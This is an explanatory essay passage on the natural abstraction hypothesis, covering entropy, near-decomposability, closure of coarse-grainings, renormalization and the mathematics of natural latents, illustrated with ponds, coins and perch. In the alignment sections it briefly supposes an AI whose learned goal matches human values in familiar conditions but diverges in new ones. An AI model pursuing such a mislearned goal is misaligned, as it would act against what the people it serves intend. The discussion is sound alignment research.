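# Natural abstractions at many scales, and what decides which one an agent uses

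## The question: one world, many good descriptions

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world favours certain ways of summarising it, so many different capable learners will arrive at the same concepts. Much of the work on the hypothesis comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, because a machine that has our concepts should be easier to direct. The difficulty is that almost everything worth describing has several good descriptions, at different scales.

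Many descriptions of a pond are true at the same moment. It is a mass of water molecules with some dissolved gases and salts. It is also a great many cells, most of them bacteria and algae. It can also be described as a few hundred fish, as a handful of populations (perch, pike, roach, water fleas), or as a single ecosystem through which energy and nutrients pass.

Molecules are the right level for explaining why the pond freezes from the top down. Water is densest at about 4 °C, so colder water stays at the surface, and ice floats. But molecules can't be used in practice to predict how many perch there will be next spring, because a pond of a thousand cubic metres holds roughly 3 × 10³¹ water molecules, too many to measure or compute with. Cells explain why the water went green in a warm week, since algal cells were dividing faster than anything ate them. They don't help predict where the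 pike is lying in wait, although the pike is made of cells.

An angler who wants to know whether a pike will take the bait is right to think about individual fish. But individuals are a poor guide to whether the pond will still have pike in fifty years, when all of today's will be dead. That question calls for thinking about populations. An angling club can use a count of each species and its birth and death rates to work out how many perch its members may take each year without running down the stock, though the same figures are useless to a vet with one sick carp. If fertiliser washes in from a field, the algae multiply, die and rot, the rotting uses up the oxygen, and the fish suffocate. Following that chain requires looking at the whole ecosystem, which is the wrong level for predicting which of two perch will get the worm.

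An *abstraction* is a summary of a system that keeps some information about it and discards the rest. "The pond has 212 perch" keeps the number of perch but discards each one's location and age, and everything about the water. A *coarse-graining* is a rule that groups detailed states together and treats each group as one state. For example, all arrangements of the pond's molecules that amount to 212 perch go into one group, and all those that amount to 213 go into another. *Granularity*, or level, is how finely a description divides its subject.

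Engineers move between levels in the same way. *Natural Abstractions*, a long review by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023), describes a computer as electrons moving through its chips, then as voltages at various points, then as an idealised logical circuit. The voltages are usually nearly as good as the electrons for predicting what the machine will do, and there are vastly fewer of them to track. The review points out that discarding information at random would probably lose crucial facts and keep useless ones. Which facts are crucial depends on what one needs to predict.

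### Measuring what a summary keeps

Information theory has units for this, and coins are enough to introduce them. *Entropy* measures uncertainty. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

and the unit is the bit. A flip of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none.

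Now put two coins in a bag, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. Somebody draws a coin at random, keeps quiet about which it is, and flips it twice. Heads and tails are equally likely on each flip taken alone, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. Yet the first flip is a clue to the second. If it comes up heads, the coin is probably the one that favours heads, and the chance of heads on the next flip rises from 50% to 82% (that is, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The uncertainty that remains about the second flip once the first is known is its *conditional entropy*, here the entropy of an 82–18 split, or 0.68 bits. *Mutual information* is the size of the drop:

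$$I(X_1;X_2) = H(X_2) - H(X_2 \mid X_1) = 1 - 0.68 = 0.32 \text{ bits}$$

It runs both ways, so the second flip is worth exactly as much to someone guessing the first.

Suppose the person then reveals that the coin is the one that favours heads. The chance of heads on the second flip is now 90%, whatever happened on the first. The first flip was only ever useful as evidence about the coin, and once the coin is known there is nothing left for it to add. The two flips are *conditionally independent* given the coin $C$, which means that

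$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid c) = P(x_1 \mid c)\,P(x_2 \mid c)$$

The probability of two heads from this coin is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Given the coin, the mutual information between the flips is zero.

This pattern, in which one hidden fact accounts for everything several observations have in common, also appears outside gambling. In *Natural Latents* (2025), the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell give the example of a gas at thermal equilibrium. The molecular states of two well-separated chunks of the gas are independent once one knows the temperature, which plays the role of the coin. The temperature is their standard example of a *natural latent*, roughly a variable that accounts for what the parts of a system share and that an observer can also recover from the parts. Much the same holds for jars of water from either end of a pond that has settled to a single temperature.

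The coins also show how much coarse-grainings can differ. Ten flips of the unknown coin have 1,024 possible sequences, and counting the heads sorts them into eleven groups, from none to ten. There was 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin came out of the bag. The count resolves about 0.997 bits of it, exactly as much as the full sequence would, because the order of the flips gives no further information about the coin. Sorting the sequences by whether the number of heads is odd or even resolves nothing, because an even number is equally likely with either coin. For identifying the coin, then, the count is a good summary and the odd-or-even rule is a bad one. But someone who had bet on the third flip would need to know its result, which the count leaves out.

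### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth proposed an early version of the hypothesis in *Alignment By Default* (2020), starting from a puzzle about neural networks. Networks trained only to predict, without anyone labelling trees for them, often have a simple internal marker for trees, such as the activity of one neuron or of a few neurons in a certain proportion. Prediction does not require such a marker, because a simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict whatever the trees did without any component that represented the trees.

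Wentworth's explanation was that "tree" is a natural abstraction. Noise in the air drowns out the effects of the exact positions of a tree's molecules, so only a much smaller set of facts about the tree makes a predictable difference to anything far away. A learner that cannot store every molecule's position has good reason to keep those facts and discard the rest, and this is true for learners of many different designs.

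The next year, Wentworth (2021) stated the claim more fully in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, dividing it into three parts. First, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself ("abstractability"). For example, a gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but predicting the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. Second, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language ("human-compatibility"). Third, a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries ("convergence").

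The success of science makes it hard to deny that good summaries exist. It is less certain that a machine would find the same summaries people use. Wentworth treated this as an empirical question, but the tools to test it did not yet exist. He hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could identify the abstractions in an environment, and then check whether they resembled human concepts.

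Theory has advanced faster than testing. In 2023 Jenner and colleagues observed that major experiments had not appeared and that no theorem implied that different learners would converge. Wentworth and Lorell have since proved a theorem about translation, which gives the conditions under which one agent can be sure that its hidden variable is a function of another agent's. The proof assumes that the two agents make the same predictions and agree on how to divide what they observe into parts, so it does not show that agents will come to share concepts. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes natural latents as "a major foothold" on the problem, though the work's main focus had shifted by then.

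### Why it matters whether an AI has our concepts

People have preferences about things like trees, cars and other people, and few if any about particles. So to give a machine a human goal, we have to connect the goal to something in the machine's own model of the world.

A thought experiment in Wentworth's 2020 post shows why an accurate model is not enough. In it, a flawless simulation tracks some human beings molecule by molecule. The simulation contains their values in the same sense that the people themselves do, and it correctly predicts everything they do because of those values. But an engineer still could not make those values the target of an AI system without knowing which pattern among the molecules corresponds to them. If natural abstraction works, a trained network may already have done much of the sorting needed to find that pattern. Wentworth guessed at the time that there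 was about a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. Wentworth also guessed that there was about a 10% chance both that this would happen and that ordinary training would then happen to latch on to that representation and produce an aligned system.

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) explains where he disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI. It also describes the worse alternative, in which an AI's concepts are alien to ours. In that case, a faithful translation of any human concept into the AI's internal terms will be long, and whoever trains the AI will need very high precision to instil it. A goal the AI learned slightly wrong could agree with ours in familiar conditions but diverge from it in new ones.

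Shared concepts would still leave much to do. *Convergence of abstractions* describes building an optimiser that targets a learned representation of human values, and calls this idea "far from a sufficient plan" for safe superintelligence. It claims only that the work gets easier if the environment, rather than the peculiarities of each system, determines which abstractions there are to find.

### The objection and the reply

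If molecules, cells, fish, populations and the ecosystem are all natural ways to describe the pond, then the world does not determine which description an agent uses, so the agent's goals must. An agent's concepts therefore depend on its goals. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood (2024) used other examples to reach a similar conclusion.

The *shared-candidates reply* is that the environment fixes a common set of candidate abstractions, and an agent's goals only determine which of them it uses. Wentworth gave this answer under Harwood's post, saying that any given environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions and that an agent with narrow aims or modest abilities will typically use some subset of it.

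### Available, learned, acted on

It is easy to argue past one another here, because "which abstractions does an agent have?" can mean several things.

The question can be about which abstractions are *available*. That depends on the pond, and it would have an answer even if nobody ever looked. Part of the issue is whether the available abstractions form a definite list. Jenner and colleagues illustrate this with a gear that has both a speed of rotation and a temperature. One could track the speed, the temperature, or some weighted sum of the two, and varying the weights gives an endless family of quantities that shade into one another. The hypothesis requires that speed and temperature be natural and that most of the mixtures not be. Otherwise the possible concepts would form a continuum, and two agents could hold slightly different ones without either having made a mistake.

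Which abstractions an agent *learns* depends on its senses, its memory and what has happened to it. A person who has never seen snow has no concept of snow. Harwood imagines two systems that are alike except that one sees the world through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. Only the first is likely to form a concept of blue. Neither case shows that snow or blue was unavailable. Wentworth replied that a capable enough learner can make up for such gaps, as people did when they built instruments for infrared and radio. Jenner and colleagues find a strong form of this claim in Wentworth's work, that general-purpose systems can in principle learn all the natural abstractions, even if each has learned only some of them at any moment.

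An agent can know several abstractions of a system and *act on* one of them. A freshwater biologist knows the pond at all five levels. When the angling club asks how many perch its members can take, the biologist thinks about populations. When the farmer next door asks about fertiliser, they think about flows of nitrogen and oxygen. The pond and the biologist's knowledge are the same in both conversations.

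This last matter is the pressing one for anyone who wants to give an AI system a goal, and having many shared concepts may make it harder. Charlie Steiner (2022) titled one short post in his series *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar* "One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them". Suppose the owner of the pond tells a machine to keep it healthy. The machine and the owner may both have good concepts of dissolved oxygen, the number of fish, and the whole community of plants and animals, but the right action depends on which concept the machine uses. Stocking the pond with carp would raise the number of fish at once, but the carp would then root up the plants and cloud the water for everything else that lives there.

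## What makes a level a good candidate

Adding the weight of everything in a pond's northern half to the number of perch in its southern half gives an abstraction of the pond, but a useless one. The shared-candidates reply works only if some test can rule out such abstractions without referring to what anybody wants. A *candidate abstraction* is one that passes such a test. People have been proposing tests since at least the 1960s, and some are much stricter than others.

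### Fast inside, slow between

Imagine a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between the rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle is at a different temperature. A few hours later the temperature has evened out within each room, but one room may still be much warmer than the next. After several days the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

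Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) uses this example to explain *near-decomposability*. A system is nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. For the building, let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of temperature difference between them. In a table of these rates, with cubicles from the same room next to each other, the large values all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, one per room. All values outside the blocks are smaller than some small number $\varepsilon$.

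Over a short time, each room's temperature then changes almost independently of the others. Over a long time, it depends on the other rooms only through their average temperatures. So after the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building, whatever the readings are for. Someone who instead grouped one cubicle from each room would have to keep checking the other cubicles to predict the group's temperature.

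Simon thought much of nature was like this. Breaking a covalent bond, the kind that holds a molecule together, takes about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while breaking a hydrogen bond between molecules takes about 10. If we ignore the weaker bonds, a glass of water divides into separate molecules. The pond has a similar gap, where a perch's heart and gills affect each other within seconds but the births and deaths that change the perch population take months.

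How small $\varepsilon$ must be is a matter of judgement, and fewer systems meet a stricter standard. Simon also saw that the evidence might be biased. If important systems exist without this kind of structure, people may fail to notice or understand them, so the levels we see could partly reflect the limits of our minds.

Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers gives a reason to expect levels. Both make watches of 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles each watch as a single unit, which falls apart if the phone interrupts him before he finishes. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and so on, so an interruption loses only a few parts' work. If the chance of interruption is 1% for each part added, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long per watch. Evolution is also interrupted, so the complex things that exist probably consist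 of stable parts that came before them. Simon did not take the number seriously for biology, but the reasoning applies whether or not anyone observes the result.

### Peaks along the size scale

In *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, the philosopher William Wimsatt (1994) took up Simon's idea and described levels as "local maxima of regularity and predictability". He argued that if we plot how regularly things behave against their size, from atoms upwards, the graph for our world has peaks. Atoms and molecules make sharp peaks. The peaks for larger things are lower and wider, because larger things have more ways of interacting and so more exceptions to any rule about them. Wimsatt also drew graphs for imaginary worlds, including one with no regular peaks.

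Good levels depend on how a system is organised, not just on convention. We could, for example, define a new level every time two similar things join together. This works for the first few divisions of a fertilised egg, which go from one cell to two, four and eight. Then some cells begin to divide faster than others, some die, and whether a cell is on the inside starts to matter. By the time there is an animal, grouping its cells by powers of two picks out nothing of interest, and tissues and organs are better units.

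Size explains a good deal of this, because it affects which forces dominate. A speck of dust and a bacterium have little in common, but in water both jiggle as molecules hit them. A black hole the size of a bacterium would not, because it would be so massive that the matter around it would affect it only in bulk. Each nearby object, however, would respond to the black hole individually. Wimsatt suggests that this puts the black hole at a higher level, and that two things are at the same level when they respond to each other as individuals. By this standard a pike and a perch share a level, but a pike and a water molecule do not, since the pike feels only the average effect of an enormous number of molecules, as pressure or warmth.

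Wimsatt's account is attractive but imprecise. He says that the entities at a level have "rough closure", meaning that they mostly interact with one another, but he gives no unit for measuring regularity.

### Patterns and compression

Daniel Dennett had already suggested such a unit in *Real Patterns* (1991), which considers a picture made of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. It is much shorter to say "ten black, then ten white, and so on" and then list the dots that break the rule. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of that description. As stray dots are added, the list of exceptions grows until the description saves nothing and there is no pattern left.

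Dennett's best illustration of levels is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. At every tick, a square with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on, a square with exactly two stays as it is, and all others go off. This rule determines everything that happens. Yet certain groups of five squares, known as gliders, reappear every four ticks one square further along a diagonal, so they move across the grid even though no square moves. Someone who thinks in gliders can predict much of what will happen without working out each square, though the predictions are riskier because a stray piece of debris can wreck a glider. One can even build a chess-playing computer from gliders and other patterns, on a grid of about 10¹³ squares. Anyone who recognises it as a chess computer can guess its next move by looking for a good one, which is far easier than calculating trillions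 of squares over many thousands of ticks.

More than one pattern can pass the test. Suppose Jones bets on a sequence of dots using a simple rule that is often wrong, while Brown has found some order in Jones's errors and uses a more complicated rule that is seldom wrong. Brown wins more often, but Jones has less work to do and can place more bets, and both get rich. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real, and that choosing between them depends on how much errors cost and how much effort one can spare. This is close to the shared-candidates reply, because the gambler's circumstances determine only which of the patterns in the data to use.

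James Ladyman and Don Ross built a theory of what exists on this idea in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They hold that to exist is to be a real pattern, and that which patterns there are depends on the scale at which one examines the world. Cats exist at the scale of a living room but not at the scale of quantum physics, and on this view electrons are no more real than cats. Ladyman and Ross also require a pattern to capture something that would be lost without it, so a redundant description of a pond does not add to the list of things in it.

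Compression is open to dispute as the right measure. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that data scientists' practice undermines Dennett's use of compression to justify high-level models. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of Dennett's essays, points out that Dennett is concerned with a single set of data. A particular run of a thousand coin flips has no shorter description than the list of results, but the process that produced it can be described simply as tossing a coin. For processes, one can ask how much of the past is worth keeping to predict the future, which leads to a more exact test.

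### Closure

A coarse-graining has *closure* if its present state predicts its future as well as the full detail would. Closure is simplest to check in a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present one, with fixed probabilities.

A perch can be at the north end of a pond ($a$) or the south end ($b$), and near the surface (1) or near the bottom (2), which gives four states. Each row of the table shows where the perch may be an hour later.

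| Now | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ (north, surface) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| $a_2$ (north, bottom) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| $b_1$ (south, surface) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| $b_2$ (south, bottom) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The fish stays where it is half the time, changes depth with probability 0.4, changes ends with probability 0.1, and never changes both at once.

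Suppose we record only which end the fish is at. From $a_1$, the chance of being at the south end an hour later is 0.1 + 0 = 0.1. From $a_2$ it is 0 + 0.1, which is the same. So once we know that the fish is in the north, its depth tells us nothing more about which end it will be at next, and the same goes for a fish in the south. In general, a grouping passes if, for any two states $x$ and $x'$ in the same group and for every group $B$,

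$$\sum_{y \in B} P(x \to y) = \sum_{y \in B} P(x' \to y)$$

Mathematicians say that the chain is *lumpable* with respect to such a grouping.

There are two other ways to sort the four states into pairs. One records only the depth. The other, the diagonal grouping, puts "north and near the surface" with "south and near the bottom", and the remaining two states together. Both are also closed, but the three pairings differ greatly in how much there is to predict.

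| What we record | Pairs | Chance of a switch each hour | What the present says about the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | $\{a_1,a_2\}$, $\{b_1,b_2\}$ | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
| Depth | $\{a_1,b_1\}$, $\{a_2,b_2\}$ | 0.4 | 0.03 bits |
| Diagonal | $\{a_1,b_2\}$, $\{a_2,b_1\}$ | 0.5 | 0 bits |

The last column is the mutual information between one hour and the next. The fish spends equal time in all four states over the long run, so the end has 1 bit of entropy. Subtracting the 0.47 bits of a 90–10 split leaves 0.53 bits. The diagonal switches half the time regardless of its current value, so that value doesn't help predict the next one. The diagonal is closed only because the full detail doesn't help predict it either.

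Recording only whether the fish is in $a_1$ or somewhere else fails, because "somewhere else" combines three states with different chances of moving into $a_1$. The chance is 0.4 from $a_2$, 0.1 from $b_1$ and zero from $b_2$. The present group gives 0.07 bits of information about the next hour, whereas the exact state would give 0.20. An observer could recover some of the difference by keeping a longer record. A fish that left $a_1$ in the last hour has a 34% chance of being back an hour later, because it probably only went deeper. For a fish that has been away for a long time, the chance falls to about 9%.

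There are fifteen ways to group four states, including keeping all the detail and keeping none. Only five are closed: those two extremes and the three ways of splitting the states into pairs. Requiring closure therefore rules out two thirds of the groupings, whatever anyone wants to know about the fish. But the remaining five don't form a single sequence from fine to coarse, because neither end nor depth is a summary of the other.

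The tests also disagree with one another. The largest numbers in the first table lie in two blocks, one for each end, so Simon's method would pick out only the ends. Which end the fish is at also persists longer than its depth. Five hours later, there is still a 66% chance of finding the fish at the end where it started, while its chance of being at its original depth has gone back to almost exactly 50%.

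### Levels that run like software

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of closure, starting from a comparison with computers. When a program adds two numbers, the answer depends on the numbers, not on what particular electrons are doing. Software follows its own rules, and the question is which natural systems also have levels that follow their own rules.

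Let $X$ be the detailed process and $Z$ a coarse-grained version of it. *Informational closure* means that the past of $X$ is no better than the past of $Z$ for predicting the future of $Z$:

$$I(\text{past of } X;\ \text{future of } Z) = I(\text{past of } Z;\ \text{future of } Z)$$

Computational mechanics groups histories that lead to the same predictions into classes called causal states. Rosas and colleagues use these classes to define *causal closure*. They sort histories this way to predict $Z$, once using only what $Z$ records and once using the full detail of $X$. $Z$ is causally closed if the two sets of classes match, which means that what $Z$ records already includes every difference that matters to its future.

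A process's causal states and the transitions between them make up its "$\epsilon$-machine", the simplest model that predicts the process as well as possible. A level has *computational closure* if merging states in the detailed process's $\epsilon$-machine can produce the level's own $\epsilon$-machine.

Rosas and colleagues proved that informational and causal closure always go together. For any grouping of present states, like those of the perch, they also imply computational closure, but computational closure doesn't imply them. Suppose there are four states. States 1 and 3 always lead to one of the pair {1, 2}, states 2 and 4 always lead to one of the pair {3, 4}, and a fair coin decides which member of the pair comes next. If all four states are equally likely at the start, somebody who sees only the pairs sees a string of fair coin flips. The best model of that string has a single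 state. Merging all the states of any model also gives a model with one state, so the level of pairs has computational closure. But it lacks informational closure, because anyone who knew the exact state could predict the next pair every time.

The diagonal grouping of the perch also has an $\epsilon$-machine with a single state, the same as if we had recorded nothing, so Rosas and colleagues would count it as computationally trivial. They propose comparing $\epsilon$-machines instead of groupings, which removes closed levels that are pure noise and treats exact copies of a process as one.

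Several standard models of physics and social behaviour have non-trivial closed levels. In one, gas molecules hop at random between two chambers, and the number of molecules in each chamber is closed, so it makes no difference which molecules they are. Closed levels can also nest. In another model, a walker wanders around a network of tightly knit communities, where all links within communities have one strength and all links between them have another. The community the walker is in is closed, and so is the size of that community, which is a coarser level.

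These systems are idealised, however. Most groupings of a Markov chain are not closed, and the $\epsilon$-machines of large real systems are hard even to estimate. Probably no natural level is exactly closed. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) allows approximate as well as strict closure, but someone then has to choose the tolerance, as with Simon's $\varepsilon$.

*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) gives one reason why closed levels exist. If swapping certain states leaves the rules of change the same, then grouping the states that the swaps connect always gives a closed level. In the perch example, exchanging north and south throughout the table leaves its numbers unchanged. This swap connects $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$, which gives the depth grouping. Exchanging surface and bottom gives the ends grouping, and making both exchanges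 gives the diagonal grouping. A level can also be closed without such a symmetry.

Tracking such a level can take far less computation. With only noisy readings of where each of 40 molecules in the two-chamber gas is, a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about fourteen days to update a full set of beliefs once. Tracking only the number in each chamber would take it a few millionths of a billionth of a second. Rosas also trained small neural networks of 400 units to store the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Groupings based on these symmetries predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size did. Any learner with limited time therefore has a reason to prefer such levels, whatever its other goals.

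### When someone intervenes

A summary that predicts well can still fail when someone acts on it. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives a well-known example. Doctors used to measure total cholesterol, which is mostly the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. Suppose LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it.

Suppose also, to make the arithmetic easy, that HDL always makes up a quarter of the total. A patient with a total of 200 then has 150 of LDL and 50 of HDL, and a patient with 220 has 165 and 55. The total fixes both parts, so for prediction it is as good as the full detail, and patients with higher totals have more heart disease. But what happens if a doctor raises a patient's total from 200 to 220? If the extra 20 is all LDL, the risk goes up. If it is all HDL, the risk goes down. "Raising total cholesterol" has no single effect, because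 it is the name of two different actions. (Trials of drugs that raise HDL have mostly been disappointing, so the medical premise is shaky, but any two ingredients with different effects would make the same point.)

The total worked only because patients came with the usual mixture of the two kinds. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out that a summary that works on historical frequencies may still fail from other starting points. Lumpability protects against this because its condition must hold for every state in a group, however rare. For example, we could put the perch at any depth without making our predictions about which end it would be at less accurate.

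But an intervention can also change the rules. Suppose the owner of the pond stretches a floating boom across the middle, so that fish near the surface can no longer cross and those that would have crossed stay where they are. A perch near the bottom still changes ends with probability 0.1 each hour, while a perch near the surface never does. Grouping by end is no longer closed, because the chance of changing ends now depends on depth, but grouping by depth is still closed, because the chance of going up or down remains 0.4 everywhere. No amount of data from before the boom would have shown which grouping would stay closed. Rosas and colleagues similarly caution that their definition of causal closure guarantees what will happen under intervention only if the detailed probabilities stay the same.

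The list of candidates therefore depends partly on what people might do to a system. You can draw up the list without knowing anyone's goals, but you have to specify which interventions the candidates should withstand.

### When there are no gaps

All of this is easiest where there are clear gaps between levels, and some systems have none. When wind makes a pond turbulent, large eddies break up into smaller ones, and these into smaller ones still, until friction within the water turns the motion into heat. According to a theory Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1941, an eddy's lifetime in the middle of this range of sizes is proportional to its size to the power of two thirds. An eddy half as wide as another therefore lasts about 63% as long, and because lifetimes shrink gradually with size across this middle range, no gap separates one level from the next.

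*Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on Simon's later work, identifies non-linearity as a problem for near-decomposability, and the equations of fluid motion are non-linear. Write the speed of the water at some point as an average $\bar{u}$ plus a fluctuation $u'$. The equations involve products of speeds, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages:

$$\overline{u^2} = \bar{u}^2 + \overline{u'^2}$$

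Predicting the average flow therefore requires the last term, which the average flow does not determine. The equation for that term contains averages of three fluctuations multiplied together, and the equation for those contains averages of four. Engineers call this the closure problem and get around it by approximating one of the terms.

Systems at a critical point also lack gaps. At 374 °C and about 218 times normal air pressure, the difference between liquid water and steam disappears. Near this point, the fluid contains denser and thinner patches of every size, from a few molecules across to large enough to scatter light, which turns the fluid milky.

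Physicists study such systems using renormalization, which Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson developed in the 1960s and 1970s. They coarse-grain a system, work out what rules the coarse version follows, and repeat. The simplest example is a row of atoms that each point up or down, where each atom tends to align with its neighbours. Let $K$ be the strength of this tendency. If we ignore every second atom, those that remain behave exactly like another row of the same kind, with a weaker tendency $K'$:

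$$\tanh K' = (\tanh K)^2$$

Here $\tanh K$ is the correlation between neighbours. If it starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.81, then 0.66, 0.43 and 0.19 as we repeat the step. The row looks orderly up close and random from far away. The change happens over a distance of about ten atoms, so this system does have a scale of its own.

If we keep coarse-graining a flat sheet of such atoms at its critical temperature, its statistics settle into a pattern that stays the same, and Wimsatt's graph would have no peaks. Coarse-graining also creates new interactions between more distant atoms, so one number is no longer enough to describe the sheet exactly. Nearly all of these extra details fade with further coarse-graining, while the temperature's distance from its critical value and the strength of any outside magnetic field become more important. Different materials can therefore behave alike. Water near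 its critical point and certain magnets near theirs follow the same mathematical laws, although their atoms have almost nothing in common.

Even without gaps, the world can favour some quantities over others. But renormalization does not supply a favoured level of detail in these cases. Engineers who simulate turbulent water usually calculate the eddies larger than their grid spacing and approximate the rest. They choose the spacing based on what they need to know and how much computing power they have.

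## How natural latents form a hierarchy

Closure tests how one description of a system changes over time, while the theory of natural latents starts from what the separate parts of a system have in common. For example, two jars of water from a settled pond share a temperature, and ten flips of one coin share its bias. A given set of parts has at most one natural latent, apart from relabelling. Different sets of parts can have different natural latents, so the same system can have them at several levels.

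### The two conditions

Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be the parts of a system, and let $\Lambda$ be a *latent*, a variable that somebody posits to explain what they observe. To be natural, it must meet two conditions. *Mediation* means that the parts are conditionally independent given $\Lambda$, as the two flips were given the coin:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \lambda) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \lambda)$$

*Redundancy* means that each part alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$:

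$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) = 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with the colour of a bicycle, which one can work out from any small patch of its picture.

Their earlier post *Natural Latents The Math* (2023) asked for less. Write $X_{-i}$ for all the parts except the $i$-th. In this version, leaving out any one part must lose no information about $\Lambda$:

$$I(\Lambda; X_i \mid X_{-i}) = 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

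This is true, for instance, whenever the remaining parts still determine $\Lambda$. Take 1,000 rolls of a loaded die. Any 999 of them give almost the same estimate of the die's bias as the full thousand, so the bias satisfies the drop-one-part version. It does not satisfy the any-single-part version, because one roll gives very little information about the bias. But if the first 500 rolls count as one part and the last 500 as another, either part gives a good estimate, and the bias satisfies both versions. Wentworth and Lorell now usually require the any-single-part version, which gives tighter guarantees.

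Real systems meet these conditions only approximately. The redundancy error is the number of bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remain, $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$. The mediation error is

$$D_{KL}\Big(P(X,\Lambda)\ \Big\|\ P(\Lambda)\prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda)\Big)$$

which is the average number of bits somebody would waste by recording the parts as though they were independent given $\Lambda$. Exact natural latents are rare because they require some combinations of values to be impossible. If two chunks of gas each determined the temperature exactly, one could never indicate 10 °C while the other indicated 20 °C. With real molecules, this is only extraordinarily unlikely.

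A latent can also contain too much information. The exact tally of the die's 1,000 results is not a natural latent, although it looks like a more precise version of the die's bias. Anyone who has the tally and 999 of the rolls can work out the last roll by subtraction, so the rolls are not independent given the tally. The tally also can't be determined from only 999 rolls. The bias avoids both problems because it leaves out the exact counts.

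### Why two natural latents must agree

The central theorem concerns two latents over the same parts. If $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

To see why, we can fix a value of $\Lambda$. The parts then vary independently, so any value one part can take can occur with any values the others can take. This means we can turn any possible state of the system into any other by changing one part at a time, and every state along the way is also possible. Changing any one part cannot change $\Lambda'$, because the other parts are enough to determine it. So $\Lambda'$ is the same in all of these states, which means that $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

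A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other. They differ only in how they label the same information.

With two parts, the approximate version comes down to one inequality:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$$

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* reworks the proof in this language, replacing the diagrams that Wentworth and Lorell use. They give an example in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, knowing the second result leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. The flips are independent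 given the bias, so knowing the bias must leave at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average about the first result.

The theorem also implies that a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation and the largest that satisfies redundancy. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, the pressure and temperature together are a natural latent over well-separated chunks. Every chunk reveals whether the temperature is above 50 °C, so that fact satisfies redundancy, and the pressure and temperature must determine it. The complete history of the molecules between two chunks makes the chunks independent, so it satisfies mediation and must determine the pressure and temperature.

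Natural latents are useful for translation between agents. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent that makes those parts independent. If Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure that Bob's determines it, even if she knows nothing else about how he thinks. This guarantee requires her latent to be natural, because Bob's latent might be the whole of $X_1$ or the whole of $X_2$, either of which trivially makes the two parts independent. For her latent to be a function of his in both cases, each part must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

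The guarantee still depends on both assumptions, shared predictions and a shared division into parts.

### When predictions differ slightly

The first assumption is delicate. Wentworth's post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that carries a million bits, with input $X_1$ and output $X_2$. The channel either works perfectly, so that $X_2 = X_1$, or is broken, so that $X_2$ is random noise. Alice assigns a probability of about $2^{-50}$, or one in a quadrillion, to the channel being broken. Bob assigns the same probability to its working.

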